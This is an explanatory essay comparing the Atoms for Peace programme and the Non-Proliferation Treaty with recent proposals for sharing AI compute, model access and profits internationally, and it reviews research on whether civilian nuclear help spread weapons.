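# Atoms for Peace as a precedent for sharing AI internationally

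## What was Atoms for Peace?

Atoms for Peace was the United States' policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries on condition that they use it only for peaceful purposes. It began on 8 December 1953 with a speech by President Dwight D. Eisenhower to the United Nations General Assembly. Over the next few years, the United States leased uranium to foreign governments, American companies sold them small research reactors, and American universities trained their scientists. The United States also helped set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 to spread the technology and keep it from being used for weapons. A treaty that entered into force in 1970 made this exchange part of international law, giving countries that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection a claim to peaceful nuclear technology.

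People are discussing the policy again because a few countries and companies hold a technology, now artificial intelligence, that others want and that could do great harm. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) looked to the IAEA's dual mandate for lessons, and several proposals would have the leading AI powers share their systems in return for cooperation on safety. How well the comparison works depends on what the United States offered and what it asked in return, and those terms changed a good deal between 1953 and 1970.

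### One material, two uses

Reactors and atomic bombs both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms by neutrons. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases energy and two or so neutrons, which can split more atoms. In a reactor, engineers hold this chain reaction at a steady rate and draw off the heat, while in a bomb the reaction multiplies in a tiny fraction of a second. Material that can sustain such a reaction is called fissile, though officials in the 1950s usually wrote "fissionable".

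Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. The two kinds are chemically alike, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and passing it through a long series of filters or, in modern plants, centrifuges. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons material contains around 90 per cent.

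Getting from the lower of those figures to the higher takes less work than it seems. In natural uranium, there are about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment, only 24 of the 140 remain. A country that can enrich its own reactor fuel can therefore already do most of the separation that a bomb requires. Some research reactors use fuel that is already enriched enough for a bomb. According to David Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the United States supplied South Africa's SAFARI reactor with fuel enriched to 90 per cent.

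Plutonium offers another route to a bomb. In a working reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which is also fissile. A chemical process called reprocessing extracts it from the used fuel. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. US law classes both as "special nuclear material", according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin 2026). Either way, a bomb maker needs a physical stock that other people can weigh, guard or withhold, and American plans of the period depended on that fact.

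### The offer of December 1953

Before 1953, American policy was to keep nuclear technology at home. The McMahon Act of 1946 barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until effective international safeguards existed. That same year Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949 and the British in 1952. By then, in Fischer's account, the United States could either keep trying to contain the technology or lead a spread it could not stop and attach controls to it.

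In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) acknowledged that the nuclear knowledge several nations already had would eventually reach others, possibly all of them. He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store and protect this "bank of fissionable material" and allocate it for use in agriculture and medicine and, as a special purpose, for generating electricity where power was scarce.

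The bank was also meant to serve disarmament, because neither side could put the material it held into a bomb. Fischer, in *Looking back* (1987), a short article on the agency's first thirty years, says this was the scheme's chief purpose and that contributions would shrink the two superpowers' stockpiles until neither had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. In a passage of Eisenhower's memoirs that the IAEA reprints, Admiral Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggests keeping the bank's uranium diluted and in solution to prevent theft.

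Eisenhower recommended the plan partly because contributions could start small and without an agreed system of worldwide inspection, an issue that had helped cause the earlier talks to fail. His speech asked the nuclear powers to contribute uranium, but beyond peaceful use it set no conditions for the countries that would receive the material. Fischer reads safeguards (accounting, inspection and monitoring to detect any diversion of material to weapons) as implicit in the speech, and drafts of the agency's statute included them from 1954.

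The nuclear powers gave very little. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match the other countries' contributions, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The central element of the plan "came to nothing", in Fischer's words. Nothing would have persuaded the Soviet Union to give up much of a scarce military material. Civilian demand was also missing, because by 1957 competitive nuclear power was still years away and there was a glut of nuclear material. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. Only the civilian supply part of the speech survived, and the United States ran most of its share directly with individual countries.

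### Agreements, reactors and the agency

The U.S. Congress provided the legal basis in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1954, which loosened the rules of 1946. Section 123 required a written agreement with the other government before any nuclear cooperation. The recipient had to guarantee that it would maintain agreed security standards, not use the material for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and not pass material or secret data to unauthorised people or to other countries. The President had to determine in writing that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to the common defence and security, and the text then went before a congressional committee for thirty days.

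With such an agreement in place, American officials could share secret data on uranium refining, reactor development and even the production of fissile material, but not on weapon design. The Act also allowed the President to join an "international atomic pool" with a group of nations, which gave the idea in the speech a basis in law.

In its original form, Section 123 did not require international inspections to verify the recipient's guarantees, and no international inspectorate existed yet. Any checking depended on the terms of each bilateral agreement.

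The first agreement under the new Act was with Turkey. Eisenhower (1955) welcomed it on 3 May 1955 in his *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey*. The Atomic Energy Commission would lease Turkey up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, out of 100 kilograms that the President had approved for research abroad. That is a small amount compared with the 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, from which the IAEA today assumes a country could make a bomb. Because the United States leased the material instead of selling it, it kept ownership.

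Research reactors were the typical export of these years. Scientists use the neutrons from these reactors to test materials and make radioactive isotopes for medicine. Staff also train on them, but they do not produce electricity. Within a few years the United States had negotiated research-reactor agreements with more than thirty countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Israel, Japan and Pakistan, and twelve countries had ordered sixteen reactors from American manufacturers. Companies sold the reactors commercially, and the US government provided the fuel.

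Knowledge spread faster than hardware and was not subject to leases. American universities and hospitals opened places for foreign scientists in radiation medicine and related subjects. In August 1955 the UN held a large conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Fischer writes that by the end of the conference, almost all the secrets of nuclear technology were public.

The IAEA began work two years later. Under its statute, the agency aims to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that assistance given through it serves no military purpose. The statute preserved the bank on paper by allowing members to make available whatever fissile material they think advisable. The agency must protect its stores against diversion, sabotage and forcible seizure, and spread them out so that no single region holds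 too much.

The statute gave the agency limited inspection powers. The agency could apply safeguards to materials and equipment that it supplied or supervised, and to other activities if the governments concerned asked it to. A country could accept inspectors at one imported reactor and build a second that inspectors had no right to enter.

For several years the agency did not use even these limited powers. It had, as Fischer puts it, "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", because suppliers sent their material through bilateral deals, some with safeguards and some without. American officials knew of the worry that these deals undercut the agency. It appears in a US government paper from the late 1950s, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, which also lists American support for the agency, including half of its operating budget. The IAEA carried out its first inspection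 in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway, more than eight years after the speech.

American motives were mixed. Eisenhower spoke of serving "the needs rather than the fears of mankind", and the help with medicine, research and training was real, even if cheap electricity was much further off than the speech implied. The programme was also a way to gain influence. John Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* (2006) describes how scientists and policymakers promoted the "benign atom" to win hearts and minds in the early Cold War, starting with shipments of radioisotopes to friendly countries in the late 1940s. Another motive was commercial, since American companies, according to Fischer, had begun to fear losing markets to the British and the Canadians. Talk of the peaceful atom was also useful propaganda for an administration whose Secretary of State,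 John Foster Dulles, was just then announcing "massive retaliation", the threat to answer even a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments first signed the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Nuclear-weapon states that join the treaty undertake not to help others get nuclear weapons. All other members undertake not to make or acquire them. Articles III and IV link that pledge to civilian nuclear technology.

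Article III of the treaty, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, anywhere on its territory or under its control. Inspections now cover reactors a state builds itself as well as those it imports. No member may provide fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. The article does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept such inspections of their own activities.

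In return, the others receive Article IV, which affirms the "inalienable right" of all members to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep their pledges on weapons. Members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for developing countries. The language is generous but rather vague. It specifies no quantity of fuel or price, and it obliges no particular supplier to sell. Kerr and Nikitin similarly describe the American agreements as authorising cooperation without guaranteeing it. Article IV also doesn't mention enrichment, and governments have argued ever since about whether the right includes it.

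In return for giving up the bomb, countries also received a promise in Article VI of the treaty that all members would pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Under Article X, a member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The full bargain therefore arrived in 1970, more than sixteen years after the speech. Most of what people associate with Atoms for Peace (the fuel leases, the research reactors, the declassified papers) came earlier and on weaker terms. Whether that early sharing restrained or assisted the spread of weapons is still disputed. People who cite the programme as a model of exchanging technology for inspection are mostly describing the 1970 arrangement.

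The United States later tightened its law further with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, which required non-nuclear-weapon states to have IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities before they could conclude a cooperation agreement with it. Kerr and Nikitin report that under Section 123, the United States must now also have the right to demand its materials and equipment back if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards agreement. The recipient also needs approval before it enriches or reprocesses what it received. Fischer regards the 1978 change as the end of Eisenhower's programme.

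### What there is to share in AI

The AI systems discussed here are models, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called model weights. Developers start with random weights, feed the model vast amounts of text and other data, measure how far its output misses the target, and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the error. The finished weights fit in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

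Training a model takes computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for one answer takes little compute, but a service for a whole country's schools or hospitals needs a great deal, so a government may be short of compute even when somebody else has paid for the training.

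A developer can let outsiders use a model without giving it to them. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them, or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them, for instance by training the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. (The term "open-source" normally also implies access to the training code and some account of the data.) A developer could also give the weights privately to a single government or company under contract.

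Like uranium, an AI model can be both useful and dangerous. A model that helps a chemist plan a synthesis may also help someone else plan how to make a poison. Uranium's enrichment percentage indicates how close it is to being usable in a weapon, but AI has no single measure of how close a model is to harmful use.

The table pairs the nuclear goods of the 1950s with their nearest equivalents in AI, based on what each item lets a recipient do. Some of the matches are loose.

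| Shared, or meant for sharing, under Atoms for Peace | What a supplier could share in AI |
|---|---|
| Enriched uranium, leased as reactor fuel | Compute, as exported chips or as time in a supplier's data centre |
| Research reactors, installed in the recipient's country | Model weights, published openly or handed over under contract |
| Radioisotopes, made in the supplier's reactors and shipped abroad | Hosted access to a model that stays with the supplier |
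| Declassified reactor data and conference papers | Research on how to train, test and secure models |
| University and laboratory places for foreign scientists | Training for engineers, regulators and safety testers |
| An international bank of fissile material, which never worked as planned | An international pool of compute |
| No close equivalent | A share of AI companies' profits |

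## What do proposals for sharing AI offer, and what do they ask for?

Proposals to exchange AI technology for promises of restraint go back at least to December 2019. A US advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had asked which international AI norms the United States should lead in developing. In *AI for Peace*, Roberts (2019) suggested offering peaceful applications, in fields such as agriculture and medicine, to countries that agree to take part in global controls. The controls would mainly concern weapons. Humans would stay responsible for attacks, and systems might need an off switch.

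Roberts, a political scientist who had worked on the NPT at the State Department, did not want to copy the treaty's rules against possessing and passing on dangerous technology, because AI code was already too widely available. Companies also led in AI, whereas governments had once controlled nuclear technology. The plan mentioned inspection only as a possibility and set no penalty for a country that took the benefits and ignored the controls.

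The comparison became much more popular in mid-2023. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), academics, companies, the UN Secretary-General and the Pope were among those who proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Law and Ho also published their article on the IAEA's dual mission in 2023. The dual mission matters here because a country without an AI industry would gain little from an agency that only inspects, but might gain more from one that also spreads the technology.

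Hatz (2025) surveyed works of this kind in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "IAEA", "arms control" and "atoms for peace". She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory, and she found more in their reference lists. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI.

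That left 43, which she sorted by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety rules. The total shows that researchers use the comparison a lot, but not how well it holds. Her criteria would have excluded a sceptic who dismissed the comparison in two pages without working through a nuclear case.

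Hatz argues that we can learn from the differences in an analogy, for example by finding out why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI. Her main example is the proposed "IAEA for AI". Critics, including Law and Ho, pointed out that software is diffuse and changes quickly, so inspectors could not track it as they track nuclear material. Such difficulties led other researchers to look at monitoring hardware instead. Hatz adds that nuclear history provides existing concepts, such as deterrence, and makes radical ideas easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously.

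Her argument is sound, but it would justify comparing almost any two technologies, since almost any two differ in instructive ways. The comparison is most useful when someone can name the part of the nuclear arrangement that would fail for AI and suggest a replacement. That requires proposals with specific terms, and two from 2024 come closest.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) starts from Eisenhower's speech and asks the United States and its democratic allies to do something similar with AI. Member countries would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping high-risk systems and the means of building them away from non-member countries.

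The domestic rules would cover only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone engineer a pathogen or an autonomous system that its operators can no longer control. Models would be tested before release. The agreement would not apply to models without dangerous capabilities, which each country could regulate as it liked. Governments would identify the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

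Under O'Keefe's proposal, countries that stand to gain most from AI would have to pay for programmes that help the rest, especially members in the Global South. He lists subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash. Recipients would choose among these and take a leading part in drafting the terms. He proposes this because some people in the Global South feel that comparable IAEA programmes fell short, and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

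For nonproliferation, members would coordinate their export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They could extend these controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to weights of risky models, and would require developers to protect weights from theft. O'Keefe writes that the arrangement might at first look much like COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

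Each commitment is supposed to support the others. Safety rules and export controls burden members, and the shared benefits make up for that. Export controls stop outsiders from undermining the agreement, for instance by building systems that members have agreed not to build. O'Keefe does not say how safety rules support the other two commitments, but presumably members can share a model with less worry once somebody has tested it.

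However, the compensation does not quite match what countries would give up. Countries with chip companies or frontier developers would lose sales and bear most of the regulation, yet they would mostly be donors. A recipient with no frontier developers has little to regulate today, but it would give up the freedom to attract them later with looser rules, or to buy from whomever it likes. It is hard to say how much a government would value that freedom.

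Most countries willing to accept the whole package could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, but he expects the scheme to be much weaker if China stays out and builds an independent chip industry. Members would write common standards into their own laws. Experts from a central body would check compliance, and members would also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. A country that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier AI hardware and software.

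O'Keefe calls the analogy between AI chips and highly enriched uranium imperfect, mainly because the chips have a much wider range of harmless uses. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and AI will need its own methods. He also warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights. Sharing therefore has to strengthen recipients and still withstand their defection. These aims conflict because a country gains most from technology it controls itself, which is also the easiest to keep if it leaves.

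Despite its name, the plan resembles the NPT more than the 1953 offer, because recipients would have to regulate an industry, accept outside review and help enforce an embargo.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would both set safety standards and monitor compliance, in this case for frontier AI, and promote access to the technology. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would support the agency by barring members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had not been shown to meet the agency's safeguards. Belfield models this rule on Article III of the NPT, which places a similar condition on exports of fissile material.

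To qualify, a country would have to regulate its frontier developers in line with the agency's standards and keep track of its advanced chips. If it stopped complying, it could not import more of them, though members could reassess it once it complied again. Belfield expects an import ban to hurt even countries with plenty of chips, because new generations arrive so quickly that stockpiles soon become outdated.

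The restriction would cover a small part of the chip trade. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in an earlier study that AI chips of this grade make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Governments would introduce the agreement in stages:

1. Companies report transfers of advanced chips to a registry, with a unique identity number for each chip. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
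2. Suppliers record who is responsible for each chip at every point, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, which could confirm a chip's location or stop it from working without continuing approval from outside.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

The first three stages would also help enforce existing export controls, so governments could begin without committing themselves to the fourth.

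Belfield sees several drawbacks. Controls encourage smuggling and give countries a reason to make their own chips or find training methods that need less compute. Critics could object, as they do with the NPT, that the agreement divides countries into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits. The plan also depends on AI progress continuing to require ever more compute. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, broke that link.

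He also expects some people to see the agreement as hostile to China. He answers that American export controls already cut off China's access to advanced chips, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain it.

The agreement itself would offer little. Belfield proposes that the agency help with skills and computing infrastructure, but he describes this help in far less detail than the controls. The main reward is permission to buy chips, which is valuable only because suppliers restrict their sale. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 similarly worked by relaxing an earlier ban.

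*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) warns that this kind of offer could be coercive. A leading AI country could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then ease the restriction in return for concessions. The recipient might end up worse off than if nobody had proposed a bargain.

### Resources, access and profits

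That report, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is the most detailed guide to what countries could share. Dennis and colleagues define benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries and help for workers whose jobs AI takes over. Others want those countries to be able to develop, adopt and regulate AI according to their own values and needs, which the report calls technological self-determination.

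Leading AI states may also have strategic reasons to share AI. They could make access conditional on safety standards, or use it to win support for their export controls and customers for their companies. A country with a secure share of the benefits might feel less need to race to build its own frontier system. Dennis and colleagues cite Chips for Peace as an example of a conditional bargain.

The report divides the options into resources, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Resources include compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Compute is the most flexible because a recipient can use it to train, adapt or run a model. Donors could subsidise chips or cloud computing, or set up a common pool, much as European governments pooled money for particle physics at CERN. Cloud computing suits a cautious donor because the donor can reduce or withdraw it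 later.

Each resource is of limited use without the others. A country with chips also needs engineers, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. Sharing resources can also help someone build a dangerous system, and leading states may not want to strengthen competitors. In some models of AI competition, sharing technology can bring a lagging country close enough to the leader that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

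A supplier can avoid some of this by sharing finished systems, either through hosted access or as open-weight models. The recipient does not have to pay for training, and companies gain users. Governments could subsidise the service, or companies could charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus at the standard price of $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

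Lower prices also have drawbacks. Customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the discount, and some AI companies were already operating at a loss. A subsidy does little for people who are offline. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet access, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. Wider access to powerful systems also increases the risk of misuse, although providers that host the systems can limit what users do.

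Money is the most flexible benefit, since recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate profits that they could earn only through fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs. A company may be more willing to make this promise before it has the money. Governments could also tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad.

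Getting companies or governments to pay would be hard. Company directors have duties to their shareholders, and OpenAI, which had capped its investors' returns, was reportedly planning to remove the cap when Dennis and colleagues were writing. Governments also have a poor record on aid. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7 per cent of national income. Even if they paid, somebody would have to decide how to divide the money between countries and whether to give it to governments or individuals.

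These problems make it hard to serve all the motives at once. A country that wants to run its own AI industry needs chips, skills and perhaps weights, which suppliers have most reason to withhold. Hosted access is easier to offer because the supplier can end the service, but that makes the recipient dependent on the supplier. Cash avoids most of the security problem, but by itself it gives the supplier little oversight of how the recipient uses AI.

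Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk measures, such as digital infrastructure and specialised applications for health or farming, while governments negotiate the rest. One forum they had in mind, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, has since met in Geneva with about 170 countries, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*.

### Sharing without a bargain

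Many people who call for sharing AI see it as something richer countries and companies owe to others, or as sensible development policy, rather than as a trade. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, start from the structural imbalances within which AI develops and the way rivalry between the United States and China affects who receives its benefits. On that view, a bargain on the supplier's terms could look like part of the problem.

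*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) is an Oxford proposal for combining fairness with security. It defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of, and access to, AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It has three pillars: redistributing economic gains; transferring technology and building local capacity; and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries of the Global Majority (the regions outside the West where most people live) need before they can benefit.

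The Oxford framework has elements similar to those of O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, in which sharing helps win acceptance of safety rules and export controls. But the framework treats fair access as a goal in its own right, with safety as a limit on how countries pursue it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes public infrastructure with open-weight models, multilingual datasets and free computing credits, modelled on India's digital payment system. The paper, written for the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, also suggests that patent pools, which have widened access to medicines, could do the same for AI techniques. It appeals to the internationally recognised right to share in the benefits of science. It calls for safeguards on open models but does not require recipient governments to renounce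 anything or admit inspectors.

Other development proposals take their models from outside the nuclear field. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds at the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. Its precedents for helping developing countries include World Trade Organization technical assistance and World Health Organization capacity-building. Belfield recounts that before the 2025 Paris AI summit, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

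Developers who release a model openly ask for even less. People in almost any country can use an open-weight model without their government signing an agreement. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer gets no pledge from the user's government and has no practical way to take the model back. Dennis and colleagues count open models as a way of sharing access and report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded freely available models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times. Each capable open model also weakens the bargains, because a government has less reason to accept conditions for something it can download.

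The table sets the main proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What is shared | With whom | On what condition | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Peace (Roberts) | Peaceful applications, such as farming and medicine | Countries that join global controls | Taking part in the controls, perhaps with inspection | No penalty set |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Model access, computing capacity, training, cash | Members, especially in the Global South | Domestic safety rules and nonproliferation | Possible expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
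| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Permission to import advanced chips | Countries that meet the agency's safeguards | Regulating frontier developers and tracking chips | No more imports until the country complies |
| GovAI options (Dennis and colleagues) | Resources, access or profits | Mainly low- and middle-income countries | Varies with the motive for sharing | Varies; a provider can withdraw cloud computing or hosted access |
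| Oxford framework (Adan and colleagues) | Economic gains, technology, skills | Global Majority countries | Safety, including limits on dangerous capabilities | No penalty in the recommendations for the India summit |
| Open release | Model weights | Anyone | At most, the terms of a licence | The developer cannot recall the weights |

The bargains are much more definite about what recipients must do than about what they would receive, so a government that signed would have to take the return largely on trust. The 1955 American agreement with Turkey at least specified an amount of uranium. Neither O'Keefe nor Belfield says how much computing capacity or money a country would get, or for how many years, and O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows what an attractive and just scheme would look like. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is vaguer still.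 Its article on benefits commits members only to work together "in good-faith" on measures to distribute them globally.

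## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology restrain the spread of weapons?

Proposals such as Chips for Peace assume that a supplier can slow the spread of a dangerous technology by sharing its useful part on conditions. The main historical evidence for this is Atoms for Peace, and political scientists disagree about what it achieved. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and even today only nine do. Yet India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

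A civilian nuclear programme gives a country trained staff, plutonium in its used fuel, and a respectable reason to buy the plants that make bomb material. It also brings in inspectors and makes the country depend on foreign suppliers, who can stop the trade. Several researchers have tried to find out whether civilian help does more to spread weapons or to restrain them by comparing countries that received more help with countries that received less.

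### Evidence that sharing spreads weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that suppliers often consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors.

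The security threat matters because civilian help makes a bomb cheaper to build, but a government that feels safe has little reason to build one. It may want one years later, after a war or a rival's nuclear test. A supplier that considers only what the recipient wants when they sign the agreement would miss this risk.

Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance: How "Atoms for Peace" Programs Cause Nuclear Insecurity* (2012) separated the agreements by type and again found that countries with agreements on nuclear energy were more likely to pursue weapons.

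In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) looked at a much narrower kind of help. He counted assistance as "sensitive" if a state helped another design or build nuclear weapons, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000. His data cover 156 countries year by year. He measured whether a country got a bomb, whereas Fuhrmann also looked at whether it started a weapons programme.

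Sensitive assistance raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711 per cent, to about eight times that of an otherwise similar country. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. Industrial capacity had a larger effect. Countries above a certain level of steel and electricity production had about thirty times the risk of those below it.

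These are large multiples of a small risk, and they rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The result holds if any one of the three is left out, but Kroenig reports that it is no longer statistically significant if any two are left out.

The three cases also look little like Atoms for Peace. France built Israel a reprocessing plant and gave it a weapon design, and China gave Pakistan a design and highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union supplied China with parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, partly to strengthen it against the United States. The 711 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects cases in which one state knowingly helped another towards a bomb.

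Kroenig also reports, in a note, that countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggests that the NPT's exchange of technology for restraint may be working. Part of the result may simply reflect timing, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had bombs before anyone was exporting reactors.

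His finding on reactors is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated Fuhrmann's *International Security* article in the same journal, but did not settle the dispute.

Help from an international agency may not be safer. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that countries receiving technical aid from the IAEA on the fuel cycle, the chain of processes from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. In their introduction to the journal issue containing the study, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) placed it alongside the earlier work by Kroenig and Fuhrmann. The finding counts against having a single agency both spread AI and police it.

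### Evidence from power reactors

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) asked whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to seek the bomb. His main data start in 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, and run to 2000. They contain about 6,200 observations, each covering one country in one year.

Countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes in 0.17 per cent of years, against 0.25 per cent for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, countries with reactors have the higher rate, 0.51 per cent against 0.20. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. These last two rates are based on about four new weapons programmes in one group and eleven in the other.

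Miller then ran nine statistical models, using three measures of nuclear energy with and without allowances for wealth, industry and politics. None showed a clear effect, though in seven of them energy programmes were associated with lower odds of starting a weapons programme. Where the estimate was positive, it was modest once he allowed for wealth and industry. The odds were 40 per cent higher with an energy programme, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

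The order of events also counts against the idea that power stations lead to bombs. Only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) started a weapons programme after an energy programme, and only Argentina had a power reactor running when it did so. Scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued weapons.

Among countries that pursued nuclear weapons from 1954 onward, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme acquired them, compared with three of the eight without one. This comparison is sensitive to how countries are classified. North Korea briefly had power reactors under construction, and counting it as having an energy programme changes the success rates to 50 per cent with a programme and under 30 per cent without. Under two other researchers' lists of weapons programmes, the advantage for countries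 with energy programmes mostly disappears or reverses.

Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also make it politically harder, because other governments watch countries with reactors closely and can hurt them by stopping nuclear trade. To test whether countries with reactors are watched more closely, he used sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme's progress in 15 per cent of cases where the country had a power reactor working or under construction, and in 52 per cent of cases where it did not.

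However, overestimates rose from 15 to 48 per cent, so the share of correct assessments hardly differed. Analysts may have been more suspicious of countries with reactors without being better at detection. Suspicion can still restrain a government, and Miller found that countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years if they had an energy programme, compared with 9 per cent if they did not.

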